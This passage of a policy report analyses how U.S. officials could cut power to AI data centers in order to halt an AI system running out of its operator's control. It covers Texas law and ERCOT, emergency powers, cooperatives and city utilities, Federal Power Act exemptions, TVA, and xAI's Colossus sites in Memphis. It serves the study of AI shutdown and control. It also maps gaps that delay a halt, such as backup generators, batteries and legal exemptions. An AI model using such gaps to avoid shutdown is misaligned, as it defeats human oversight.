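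Under the backup-power provision, ERCOT must first set a threshold, before or during an energy emergency alert, at which it may warn these customers that an instruction could follow. It must then use all its available market services, such as reserve power and paid cuts in demand, except those that keep the grid's frequency steady. After taking both steps, it may direct the utility to require the customer either to start its backup generators or to curtail its load. The bill as introduced in the Texas Legislature was stricter with customers. It would have let ERCOT require them to run their generators during an energy emergency alert after reasonable notice. ERCOT would not have had to use its market services first, and customers would not have had the option to curtail instead.

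A data center would presumably choose the generators, which would relieve the grid but leave a dangerous AI system running. The instruction cannot authorize a breach of emissions limits, so a site with strict limits on its diesel engines might have to cut some of its load, which would slow an AI system only incidentally.

The paid service would be even less useful for a halt, because it requires a willing customer and a day's notice. It also may not exist for some time. *Now What?*, written by the law firm Lloyd Gosselink after September 2025, found no filings yet in the commission's project to create it.

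Data centers beside existing power plants face a separate review. ERCOT has up to 120 days to study such an arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, deny it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. The conditions can require the data center to reduce its load during certain events. According to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), ERCOT will recommend curtailing these customers before other firm loads. But any condition must be necessary for grid reliability, so the commission could not easily use one to guard against dangerous software.

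### The commission's rules in late 2026

The commission has adopted most of the relevant rules. The Texas Secretary of State published the commission's rule on data centers beside existing power plants in April 2026. On September 18, the commission adopted its general standards for connecting large customers. According to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026), the standards are milder than the March draft and drop a non-refundable connection fee.

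That fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). Customers now pay a flat $100,000 for an initial study and can fall up to 24 months behind schedule before their utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT. These terms concern who pays for the grid and who keeps a place in the queue. Mondaq's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas*, written before the draft appeared, predicted that the same rules would also implement the backup-generation provision.

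On July 9, 2026, the commission voted unanimously to require data centers to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. The aim is to avoid cascading outages, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026). When many data centers disconnect at once, as they did in Northern Virginia in 2024, supply suddenly exceeds demand and the grid's voltage and frequency can swing. Commission staff saw these swings as a danger that grows with each new large computing site, according to *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026). A halt across multiple sites would deliberately cause the same kind of shock. ERCOT would probably want to disconnect the campuses in stages and reduce generation to match, which would be slower than opening every breaker at once.

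Senate Bill 6 applies to cooperatives and city utilities. Most of the code's chapter on electricity competition does not, but the act adds the load-shedding provision, which names both kinds of utility, to the list of exceptions. The backup-power provision mentions only an "electric utility or municipally owned utility", but it probably covers cooperatives too, because another subsection preserves their right to impose requirements "in addition to" the state's standards.

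That subsection could matter more to a halt than the state's own rules. It bars the commission from limiting what cooperatives and city utilities may require of their large customers. A cooperative or city utility could perhaps add a clause to its service terms that lets it disconnect dangerous AI systems, without waiting for the commission.

### The August 2026 pause on new connections

By the summer of 2026, large customers were asking to connect 474 gigawatts of demand to the ERCOT grid, more than five times its record peak. About 90 percent of the requests came from data centers. On August 3, Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process and to let none proceed until they had finished (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*).

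Abbott issued his directive in a letter to Thomas Gleeson, the commission's chair, and Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, according to Akin Gump's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit*. He said they must deny connection to any project that fails "the requirements set forth by the PUC and ERCOT, and by state law", as quoted in E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*. The letter thus relied on powers the two bodies already had. ERCOT's rules, for example, already allowed it to check developers' statements about their projects. ERCOT had planned an audit before the letter, and *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes the directive as changing the timetable and adding requirements.

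The letter alone probably could not bind ERCOT. Under a 2023 law, even the commission must normally adopt a rule, decide a contested case or pass a written order by majority vote before it can direct ERCOT to take official action. But the governor appoints the commissioners and the commission controls ERCOT's budget, so neither body had much reason to resist.

ERCOT complied the same day. It postponed "Batch Zero", its first combined study of large connection requests, as Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reported. On August 7 it withheld notices to developers about their status in the study.

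By stopping the study, ERCOT breached its own rules, which the commission requires it to follow. It asked the commission afterwards, on August 10, to excuse the breach for good cause, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The commission discussed the request on August 14 but put off acting on it until its August 20 meeting. ERCOT therefore held up hundreds of projects for at least ten days on the basis of a letter, without the formal permission its own lawyers thought it needed.

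ERCOT also refused to let new data centers and cryptocurrency mines start drawing power until it had verified them, so the pause could delay a building that was finished and waiting for electricity. The pause did not apply to data centers that were already running, Texas counties on other grids, or sites that generate all their own power with no ERCOT connection. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers faced possible delays and that many other projects fell outside the directive.

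Developers cooperated much more when they risked losing a grid connection. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the commission had earlier asked 377 data center companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. During the audit, ERCOT received responses from 93 percent of 465 projects. The two groups and their questions differed, but a developer who ignored the second request risked its place in the queue. An official who needed to know which AI systems ran at which site could put the same pressure on campuses that still wanted a connection or an expansion.

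Abbott extended the pause to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, where it was less complete. On September 21 he told the agency to stop approving environmental permits for data centers until ERCOT had finished its review. In October two advocacy groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through, evidently without staff review. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paperwork for staff to review.

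The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after Abbott's office said ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. It has since issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. ERCOT planned to give the utility commission its full findings on December 10 and discuss them a week later.

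By then Abbott had lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep data center approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. She takes office in January 2027.

### Emergency powers over a running data center

The pause worked quickly because ERCOT only had to withhold something. To comply with a similar letter about a campus already in operation, a wires company would have to disconnect a paying customer, and it would want firmer legal protection than ERCOT had on August 3. Texas has two emergency powers that might provide it. Both are broader than Senate Bill 6, but neither mentions AI.

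The Texas Disaster Act of 1975 lets the governor declare a state of disaster over an actual or imminent threat of widespread or severe harm from any natural or man-made cause. Its examples include a "cybersecurity event", so it would apply about as easily as Virginia's disaster law to an AI system that was breaking into other computers. A declaration can take effect the same day, lasts up to 30 days and can be renewed. Orders under it have the force of law.

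The Texas act goes further than Virginia's law. Once the governor has declared a disaster, the governor may commandeer or use private property if necessary to cope with it, subject to compensation. Because the act covers private property, it avoids the Virginia debate over whether electricity counts as a commodity. A governor could try to use this authority to take control of a substation or the data center itself, including its backup generators. No governor is known to have done so, and a court might well decide that the legislature intended the authority for uses such as taking trucks, buildings and bulldozers during a flood.

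The Public Utility Commission can issue emergency cease-and-desist orders to electricity companies without first holding a hearing. The grounds include conduct that is hazardous or creates an immediate danger to public safety. Texas law also lets public bodies meet on an hour's notice when there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, so the commission could issue an order within an afternoon. "Danger to public safety" also describes a rogue AI system far better than any ground in Dominion's terms of service.

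The dangerous conduct would be the data center's, so to order a wires company to stop serving it, the commission would have to argue that delivering electricity to a dangerous customer is itself hazardous. That argument is strained, although a wires company that wanted to cooperate might accept it. The order would not bind the data center, which could start its own generators.

The first few hours in court would matter most. A data center could ask a Texas judge the same day for a temporary restraining order, which could block a power cut for up to two weeks. If the judge then granted a longer injunction, the state would have an unusual advantage, because its appeal would normally suspend the injunction automatically.

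The legislature could remove much of this uncertainty in its next regular session, which begins in January 2027. Senate Bill 6 already requires utilities to prepare to cut off new campuses individually. An amendment could let them do so when a named official finds that an AI system is out of its operator's control, require the data center to keep its generators off, and extend the cutoff and generator requirements to campuses connected before 2026. For most of Texas, such a law would not need approval from FERC or agreement from another state.

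## Cooperatives and city-owned utilities

Senate Bill 6 left Texas cooperatives and city-owned utilities free to set extra requirements for their large customers. Many other states give these utilities similar independence. A local board or city council usually makes the decisions that a state commission makes for an investor-owned company.

Some cooperatives and city-owned utilities now supply large data centers. An official who wanted one of these utilities to cut off a data center would have to deal with people who answer to local customers or voters. The state commission and FERC may both lack the authority to give those people orders. Two coal plants provide some evidence of how these utilities react to a federal order they did not ask for.

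### Elected boards and city councils

The customers who own an electric cooperative normally have one vote each in its board elections, so a data center has the same vote as a household, however much electricity it uses. The board hires a general manager, whose staff operate the switches. Most local cooperatives buy their electricity from a larger cooperative that they own together. One of these wholesale suppliers is Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association, based in Colorado. Its members serve about 522,000 meters across Wyoming, Nebraska, New Mexico and Colorado, according to the *Request for Clarification and for Rehearing* (2026) that Tri-State filed with Platte River, a city-owned supplier.

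A city-owned utility may be a city department under the council or have its own board. The Orlando Utilities Commission, for example, has a five-member board that includes the city's mayor.

State oversight differs a great deal:

| State | Cooperatives | City-owned utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The State Corporation Commission regulates rates and service, but a board may change its distribution rates by up to 5 percent over three years without approval | The city sets rates and terms |
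| Texas | The board has exclusive authority over rates and terms | The city sets rates and terms, though customers outside the city limits can appeal rates to the Public Utility Commission |
| Florida | The board sets the level of rates; the Public Service Commission oversees rate structure, service territories and grid reliability | The city or its utility board sets the level of rates, and the commission has the same oversight |

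Florida's commission can require even a city utility to take measures for grid reliability in an emergency, but this power probably has the same limit as Virginia's.

A state legislature can go further, but its law must cover these utilities. In May 2026 Florida enacted SB 484, which forbids utilities from serving data centers that "foreign countries of concern" own or control, according to the Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs Law to Protect Floridians from Subsidizing Data Centers* (2026). The ban is unusual in denying electricity based on who controls a data center, without requiring evidence of strain on the grid. A similar law could deal with dangerous AI systems. But SB 484 does not apply to city utilities such as Orlando's, according to Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising, and Sierra Club's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* (2026).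 Of Florida's 57 electric utilities, 35 belong to cities, 18 are cooperatives and only four are investor-owned.

### Data centers in Santa Clara and rural Virginia

The city of Santa Clara, California, owns Silicon Valley Power, which supplies more than 50 data centers. They use about 60 percent of its electricity, or roughly 300 megawatts on average, and demand across the whole system peaks at around 700 megawatts. The elected city council, not California's utility commission, sets the utility's rates and terms of service, and the head of the utility reports to the city manager. The head of the utility would almost certainly want approval from the city manager or the council before cutting power for a reason unrelated to the electrical system.

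Santa Clara has an advantage over Dominion because the owner of the switches is also a public authority. California law allows a city council or a designated official to proclaim a local emergency when conditions put people or property in the city in extreme peril. The law's examples include cyberterrorism. The city can then issue orders to protect life and property, and the council has seven days to ratify an official's proclamation. In principle, one city government could, in an afternoon, proclaim the emergency, order a data center to keep its generators off, and then cut its power. But the peril must be inside the city, and an AI system running in Santa Clara might be doing all its damage somewhere else.

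City ownership also gives customers a constitutional argument against disconnection. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that due process required a city utility to give customers notice and a way to dispute their bills before disconnecting them. Four years earlier, in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, the Court had refused to apply that requirement to a private electricity company, because its decision to disconnect a customer was not an act of government. A data center in Santa Clara could therefore demand a hearing from its utility on constitutional grounds, while one in Dominion's territory could not. Courts let governments act first and hold the hearing afterwards in a real emergency, so the city might win, but only if a judge agreed that the emergency was real.

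Rappahannock Electric Cooperative serves parts of 22 Virginia counties. Its system peaked at around 1,000 megawatts before large data centers began to arrive, and it has forecast that they could add more than 10,000 megawatts by 2040. The cooperative set up an affiliate to buy power for them on the wholesale market, which protects its other members from the cost. The cooperative still delivers the electricity, so an order to the affiliate would not disconnect the data centers. The cooperative's elected board would decide whether to cut power, within terms of service that the State Corporation Commission regulates.

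If the local utility refused to cut the power, an official could ask the company whose high-voltage lines feed it. Dominion's lines feed many of Rappahannock's substations, and if a substation serves only one data center campus, Dominion could isolate the campus without the cooperative's help. Pacific Gas and Electric's lines feed Silicon Valley Power, but shutting off those lines would black out homes and hospitals in Santa Clara along with the data centers.

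### What the Federal Power Act exempts

Section 201(f) of the Federal Power Act exempts government bodies and some electric cooperatives from the part of the act that governs interstate transmission and wholesale sales, except for provisions that make "specific reference" to them. The exemption covers the federal government, the states, their political subdivisions (such as cities and utility districts), and the agencies and wholly owned corporations of any of these. A cooperative is exempt if it receives federal rural-electrification loans or sells less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year.

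Some cooperatives could lose this exemption by serving data centers. Four million megawatt-hours a year equals a constant demand of about 457 megawatts, and a single large AI campus can use more. A cooperative without federal loans might exceed the limit by signing up one customer, although its retail contract with that customer would stay outside FERC's control.

Section 201(b)(2) lists provisions that apply despite the exemption. They cover:

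- orders to connect with other systems or carry other companies' power, and the terms for doing so (sections 210 to 212);
- mandatory reliability standards (section 215);
- federal orders after the President declares an attack on, or other defined threat to, the grid (section 215A);
- the siting of some interstate lines, rights to use transmission, and investment in it (sections 216 to 219);
- market transparency, false information and market manipulation (sections 220 to 222); and
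- some acquisitions by holding companies, and refunds for certain short-term sales (sections 203(a)(2) and 206(e)).

Section 202(c), the Secretary of Energy's general emergency power, is not on the list, and its text does not mention cities, states or cooperatives. Read literally, it would let the Secretary give orders to Dominion but not to Santa Clara.

### The Craig order and a cooperative that went to court

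Craig Unit 1, a coal-fired generating unit in northwestern Colorado, was due to close on December 31, 2025. The day before, the Secretary ordered its owners to keep it available, citing a shortage of power in the Northwest. The five owners include almost every kind of utility. Tri-State operates the unit and owns 24 percent of it. Platte River Power Authority, which belongs to four Colorado cities, owns 18 percent. Salt River Project, a public body in Arizona, and two investor-owned companies own the rest.

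Tri-State is a cooperative, but it could not have used the exemption. It had been exempt as long as all its owners were exempt utilities. In 2019 it admitted a natural gas supplier as a member, and the next year FERC ruled that Tri-State had come under FERC's jurisdiction. Its members also include a greenhouse company and a ranching company.

Platte River is still exempt and said so in its joint request for rehearing with Tri-State, which asked the Department to reconsider, a required step before a lawsuit. But Tri-State and Platte River did not argue in that request that section 202(c) cannot apply to a city-owned utility. They cited section 201(f) mainly to complain about how the cost of keeping the plant open would be shared. Two federal power agencies in the region are exempt from most FERC regulation, and the owners did not see how FERC would make those agencies' customers pay part of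 it.

They objected to the order itself on other grounds. They argued that it took their property without compensation, because it forced them to repair a plant they were closing and to burn coal they had stockpiled for the other Craig units. They also argued that the Department should have given them a hearing first, since the forecast it relied on showed no possible shortfall before 2029, and that the Secretary had not explained why an old, unprofitable plant was the best remedy.

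The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) rejected all of these arguments. The Department wrote that the government had not taken possession of the plant and that utilities must expect costly regulation. Section 202(c) allows the Secretary to act without notice or a hearing and does not require a written comparison of alternatives.

The property argument poses a limited threat to a halt because it concerns who pays. As the owners acknowledged, when the Supreme Court found in 1951 that the government had taken a coal mine during a wartime strike, it awarded compensation but did not stop the government from running the mine. A data center or its utility could make the same claim after a power cut and perhaps win a large sum, but long after the chips had stopped. The demand for a prior hearing is a greater threat, but the owners' best point was that the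 emergency in their case was years away. That point would not help a data center if officials could show that the danger was immediate.

Meanwhile, the owners obeyed the order. By January 29, Tri-State had repaired the valve failure that disabled the unit on December 19, and it sent the Department daily reports. In April the regional grid operator called on the plant, which produced more than 67,600 megawatt-hours that month, or about 22 percent of what it could have produced at full power.

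The legal challenge moved much more slowly. The owners asked for rehearing on January 29, and the request failed automatically on March 2 because the Department had not acted on it. On April 29, Tri-State and Platte River (2026) asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to set the order aside. The Department published its full answer on June 24, twelve weeks after the original order expired. By then a second order was in force, and the Department issued a third on June 26. The owners objected to the third order too, in Tri-State and Platte River's *Request for Rehearing* (2026).

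As of May 2026, Tri-State was the only plant operator that had asked the Department to reconsider one of these orders, according to Rives (2026). Ownership may help explain this. An investor-owned company can hope to protect its shareholders by recovering its costs from customers, but a cooperative's customers are its owners. Tri-State feared that its members would bear the full cost (Tri-State, 2026). A cooperative told to disconnect its largest customer would have a similar reason to object, because the remaining members would have to cover the lost revenue.

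### The Stanton order and a city utility that did not

The Orlando Utilities Commission planned to put Unit 1 of its Stanton coal plant into "extended cold shutdown" at the end of May 2026, keeping it able to restart if needed. The Department asked about the plan on April 8, and the utility replied two weeks later that it would have enough power without the unit through 2031. On June 4 the Secretary ordered the utility to keep the unit available anyway, citing demand from data centers among other reasons.

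The utility told a local reporter that it had not requested the order but would comply (Byrnes 2026, *Energy secretary orders OUC to keep a coal-fired power plant running*). It apparently did more than the order required. The Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising, and the Sierra Club complained that the utility was running the unit more than before the order.

These three groups made the argument that Platte River had not made. In their July 2 request for rehearing, they claimed that section 201(f) bars the Department from using section 202(c) against a city utility at all. They cited a 2007 decision in which the appeals court in Washington held that FERC could not use its ordinary rate powers to make the city of Vernon, California, pay refunds. They also cited a 2014 decision that FERC could not fine a federal power agency for breaking reliability standards, even though the standards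 applied to it. The second decision suggests a further problem for anyone planning a halt, which is that a federal order may bind a public body and still be hard to enforce with a penalty.

The text supports the groups' position. Section 202(c) does not specifically mention cities, and Congress left section 202(c) off the list in section 201(b)(2) even when it added section 215A to that list in 2015. Section 202(d) mentions municipalities, but only to let them make emergency connections without coming under federal regulation. In 2015 Congress also protected utilities from environmental penalties when they act "to voluntarily comply" with a section 202(c) order, which would be an odd phrase if every recipient had to obey.

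The Department could counter by extending the argument it made in its reply to the Craig owners. The Federal Power Act leaves power plants to the states "except as specifically provided", and the Department reads section 202(c) as one of those exceptions. It could read section 202(c) as an exception to section 201(f) too, and add that Congress is unlikely to have written a wartime power that excludes city-owned utilities. But section 201(f) sets a stricter test, because a provision must mention the exempt bodies to apply to them.

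Past orders do not settle the question. In 2017 the Department gave a section 202(c) order to the Grand River Dam Authority, an Oklahoma state agency. During the winter storm of early 2026 it gave orders on backup generators to Lakeland Electric, the Florida Municipal Power Agency and the Orlando utility itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). All four had asked for their orders, so they had no reason to question whether the orders were binding. Still, a utility that recently asked for such an order would find it awkward to deny the Secretary's authority a few months later.

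Orlando did not challenge the order, but others did. In a court filing dated August 27, Environmental Defense Fund (2026) certified that the challengers had been the only parties before the Department. Five days later the Department issued a second order, in effect from September 2 to November 30, and on October 1 the groups asked for rehearing again, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

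The courts may never need to rule on the exemption in either case. As of June 2026, the appeals court had put the other challenges to the coal plant orders on hold while it considered one from Michigan, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court*. In September it struck down the Michigan order, ruling that a planned retirement is not the kind of emergency that section 202(c) covers. The court could strike down the Craig and Stanton orders for the same reason, without deciding whether the Secretary can command a city utility.

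### How independence could slow a cut

Both utilities obeyed the order to keep a coal plant open, one while suing and the other without contesting the order, so a cooperative or a city might also obey a federal order to cut power. But an order to disconnect a data center would be harder to obey. Keeping a coal plant open costs money, which the owners can try to recover through FERC, but it doesn't take electricity away from anyone. Disconnecting a data center would put the utility in conflict with its largest customer, which would have a strong reason to raise the exemption that Platte River and Orlando did not.

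The customer would argue that the utility had a contract to supply it and no legal duty to obey the Secretary. If section 202(c) does not bind the utility, cutting the power is the utility's own choice, and it cannot argue in court that federal law required it. The 2015 protection for voluntary compliance would not help, because it covers only environmental law. A careful manager would want a lawyer's opinion before acting, and probably a vote of the board or council. Public bodies usually have to announce meetings in advance, although many states allow shorter notice in an emergency. Each step might take only hours, but if the halt covered several sites, each independent utility involved would have to go through these steps separately.

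A state or local emergency order could give the utility the legal protection it lacked, if someone with the power to issue one agreed that there was an emergency. Adding a disconnection clause for dangerous AI systems to the terms of service in advance would be better. A Texas cooperative's board or the Santa Clara council could probably do this in a meeting or two, without the long wait for state commission approval that Dominion would face.

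## Federally owned suppliers: the Tennessee Valley Authority and Bonneville

Federal officials might hope that a supplier the government owns would not raise the objections that a city or a cooperative could. The two federal suppliers large enough to matter are the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the Bonneville Power Administration. TVA, a government corporation, supplies electricity to about 10 million people in seven southeastern states. Bonneville, part of the Department of Energy, sells hydroelectric power in the Pacific Northwest and runs most of the region's high-voltage lines.

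Section 201(f) of the Federal Power Act exempts the Tennessee Valley Authority and Bonneville from most of the act, as it does cities, so it is equally unclear whether a section 202(c) order binds them. That matters less for a federal supplier, because the President has other ways to pressure the people in charge. The bigger difficulty is that both suppliers sell mainly to local utilities, so a data center is usually the local utility's customer, and it may have other sources of power too.

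### The TVA board and the President

Congress created TVA in 1933. The President appoints its nine part-time directors with the Senate's consent. The board hires the chief executive and sets TVA's rates, which neither FERC nor a state commission reviews.

This lets TVA change its terms quickly, whereas Virginia's commission can spend nine months on a change to Dominion's. In August 2026 the TVA board adopted a new rate for data centers, about 10 percent higher than the old one, with an extra charge for loads above 5 megawatts. According to WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026), a TVA official showed the directors a single slide and they approved the change without asking a question.

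The TVA Act gives these powers to the board and does not say the President may give it orders. But the President can remove directors. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed TVA's chairman in 1938, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal two years later. In August 2020 President Trump removed two directors, including the chairman, because TVA was outsourcing technology jobs to companies that employed foreign workers. TVA abandoned the plan within a week. The episode suggests that a President can change a TVA decision in days without a formal power to command it, although TVA had little to lose by abandoning this plan.

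The removals of 2025 were less useful because they left the TVA board without a quorum. Trump dismissed Michelle Moore on March 27, the chairman, Joe Ritch, on April 1, and Beth Geer on June 10 (Hill Heat, *Nominations of Mitch Graves, Jeff Hagood, Randall Jones, and Arthur Graham*, 2025). He gave no public reason. *Trump kneecaps TVA board ahead of major policy decisions* (Camacho, 2025) calls the first two dismissals "perfectly legal". After Moore left, the board still had five members, the minimum for a quorum (Associated Press, 2025). On March 31 those five promoted TVA's chief operating officer, Don Moul, to chief executive, although Tennessee's two senators had asked for an interim appointee whom the President trusted. The board lost its quorum the next day, when Trump dismissed Ritch.

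TVA's board lacked a quorum for about nine months. During that time, its bylaws let it continue existing operations but not move "into new areas of activity" or change the corporation's direction, according to 99.1 The Sports Animal's *Trump Administration Nominates Four Appointees for TVA Board of Directors*. Capito (2025), who chaired the Senate committee that considered the new nominees, said TVA needed a quorum to approve applications from large power users. Trump named four candidates in July 2025. The Senate confirmed them in December, as Alabama Daily News' *Senate confirms Randall Jones, 3 others to TVA board* (2025) reported. They had taken their oaths by January 12, 2026, according to the American Public Power Association.

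If the TVA board had no quorum, control-room staff could still use existing emergency procedures. But a decision to disconnect data centers because of their software would look very much like a new area of activity. If the President dismissed directors for refusing to make that decision, there might be too few left to make it. The chief executive would remain, but answers to the board, not the President.

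None of this would be likely to arise in late 2026, because TVA would probably be receptive to a request from the White House. Trump's appointees hold a majority of the board, including its chairman, Mitch Graves. TVA also had an interim chief executive, Mike Skaggs, in August (TVA, 2026).

### TVA's contracts with local power companies

TVA sells most of its electricity to 153 local power companies, which are city utilities and cooperatives. It sells directly to only about 60 customers, mostly large factories and federal sites. Data centers used 10 percent of all TVA's power in 2025, and by that July others had asked for another 11 gigawatts, according to WKMS's *TVA will consider a new electricity rate for data centers this week* (2026). TVA has about 38 gigawatts of supply in total. (A higher figure of 18 percent, in Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center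 demand surges* (2026), is a share of industrial demand only.)

TVA's contracts with local power companies give it unusual influence over those companies' customers. Under the TVA Act, the board can set the resale rates in these contracts and add any rules it considers necessary or desirable for the act's purposes. TVA therefore supplies the wholesale power and regulates what the local companies charge for it. In Virginia, Dominion, FERC and the State Corporation Commission share those roles.

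TVA could prepare for a halt by using its contracts to require every local company to adopt a disconnection clause for dangerous AI systems, like the one a cooperative's board or a city council might otherwise add for itself. The local companies might object that AI safety has nothing to do with the purposes of the TVA Act, which include flood control, navigation and cheap electricity. But a contract avoids *Printz*'s ban on federal commands to local officials, because a city utility that signs one has agreed to its terms.

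TVA has even more influence over customers who have not yet connected. Its policy requires the board to approve any supply above 100 megawatts, and the board can attach conditions, which could include a disconnection clause. In November 2026 TVA was promoting a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new rate (DiGangi 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*), so it is already signing new data center contracts.

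### Colossus 1: a city utility between TVA and the chips

The best test of TVA's control is in Memphis, where xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, built a group of data centers called Colossus. The first, Colossus 1, buys its grid power from the city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW). MLGW buys its electricity from TVA and is TVA's largest customer.

MLGW raised the site's supply to 50 megawatts in the summer of 2024, according to Enlit. But xAI wanted 150 megawatts by the end of that year, which required a TVA board vote. In an August 2024 letter to environmental groups, MLGW (2024) wrote that it had studied whether its network could carry the load but had made no request to TVA on xAI's behalf. It did encourage TVA to approve the supply on condition that xAI agreed to reduce its demand when asked. The Memphis coalition (2024), an alliance of local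 and environmental groups, argued that MLGW should first have obtained approval from its own board and the city council.

The TVA board approved the 150 megawatts in November 2024. MLGW had described the decision as a matter between xAI and TVA, but Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, treated the application as MLGW's. He said TVA could not deny it because TVA had an obligation to serve, so "our answer will always be yes", though TVA could decide when and on what conditions (Louisville Public Media, 2024). An official trying to cut the power could find that MLGW wanted an instruction from TVA, while TVA replied that the customer's contract was with MLGW.

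In February 2026 the TVA board authorized up to 150 megawatts more for the site through MLGW, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. Cleanview (2026) puts the site's grid supply at 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment alone can draw 340 megawatts, so the site must generate some of its own power to run at full capacity.

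The interruption terms are less promising for a halt than they sound. TVA officials said in 2024 that xAI had agreed to specific terms for reducing its demand, the Memphis Flyer reported. Before the vote, Hardiman's *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* cited a person familiar with the company's thinking who said xAI planned to cut its load "down to nothing" if TVA's grid was under stress. The Memphis coalition described the same supply as firm power, which a customer can normally expect at all times. Both descriptions could be right, since a customer can buy firm power and separately agree to use less of it at certain times.

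Whatever the exact terms, they apply when the grid is under stress, and they cover how much power xAI takes from the grid, not whether its chips are running. The site has 150 megawatts of batteries to keep it powered during outages and periods of high demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. Even if xAI had promised to take nothing from the grid, it could therefore keep that promise and continue computing.

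The company buying the electricity also no longer uses the chips. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Anthropic would therefore be the operator best placed to shut down a dangerous system there, but it is not MLGW's customer at the site. WKMS reported that Anthropic pays about $15 billion a year, or roughly $1.7 million an hour. SpaceX would have a strong financial reason to contest an interruption, while Anthropic might be asking the utility to cut the power quickly.

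MLGW also lost *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft*, so its lawyers would know that it needs a genuine emergency to cut off a customer before a hearing.

### Colossus 2: a connection to TVA's own lines

Colossus 2, a larger campus on the southern edge of Memphis, comes closer to the simple case in which a federal owner can cut the power itself. In August 2026, SpaceX's AI division asked TVA to supply the campus directly, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. That month the TVA board approved an item listed only as "Load Greater than 100 megawatts". TVA's announcement did not name the customer, so it is unclear whether the item was this request.

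At the end of November, TVA announced that it had connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm that figure, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026). The connection is at 500 kilovolts, according to IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网*. TVA runs the lines at that voltage itself, so its staff could presumably cut the connection without asking MLGW. If TVA also sells the power directly, as SpaceX requested, no local utility would have a contract to protect.

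Few other AI campuses in TVA's region are likely to be this exposed. Data centers there usually buy their electricity from a local utility. Meta's data center in Huntsville, Alabama, for example, buys from the city's utility.

Even at Colossus 2, the federal government would control only part of the power supply. SpaceX plans to use a dedicated gas plant as its main source and the grid as a supplement. TVA could cut up to a gigawatt, forcing SpaceX to shut down many chips, but SpaceX would choose which ones. An order to stop a particular AI system would therefore have to go to SpaceX or to whichever company was running the system.

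### TVA's power cuts of December 2022

TVA has shown it can reduce demand across seven states within hours. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott froze equipment at TVA's power plants while people were turning up their heating. TVA ordered the local power companies to cut their load for the first time in its 90-year history.

It already had a plan. The emergency program in TVA's *Winter Storm Elliott After-Action Report* (2023) has six steps:

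| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| 10 | TVA and the local companies reduce their own consumption |
| 20 | TVA asks the public to use less |
| 30 | TVA takes the last measures available before compulsory cuts |
| 40 | Large customers with firm supply lose part of it |
| 50 | Firm customers in general face interruptions |
| 60 | TVA disconnects firm load itself |

On December 23, demand was nearly 1,500 megawatts above the forecast by 4:30 a.m. At 4:48, TVA told industrial customers with interruptible contracts to reduce their use, which lowered demand by 1,612 megawatts. But power plants kept failing, and by 9:00 TVA had lost 6,705 megawatts of generation. At 9:31 it ordered all 153 local companies to cut demand by 5 percent. It lifted the order at 11:43, after enough plants had recovered.

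The next day was worse. TVA had bought power from other systems to cover the expected shortage, but those systems were struggling too and stopped sending it. TVA ordered a 5 percent cut at 4:51 a.m. and raised it to 10 percent at 5:12. It also told industrial customers and those it serves directly to use less power. The order lasted 5 hours and 39 minutes.

Demand fell by about 2,900 megawatts on the first day and 4,800 on the second. These totals probably include the earlier savings by industrial customers, since 5 percent of TVA's demand at the time was only about 1,600 megawatts. Even so, the second reduction was several times the grid supply of either Colossus site today.

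The local companies made many of these cuts through rolling blackouts, in which each neighborhood loses power for a short time in turn. TVA specified a percentage, and the companies carried out the cuts on their own networks. WPLN News reported that the Nashville Electric Service, for example, had to cut 10 percent. A percentage order would be a poor way to stop a data center. MLGW's peak demand is around 3,000 megawatts, so it could meet a 10 percent cut by disconnecting Colossus 1 completely or by leaving it connected and blacking out parts of the city. TVA would have to name the customer, which it did not do in 2022.

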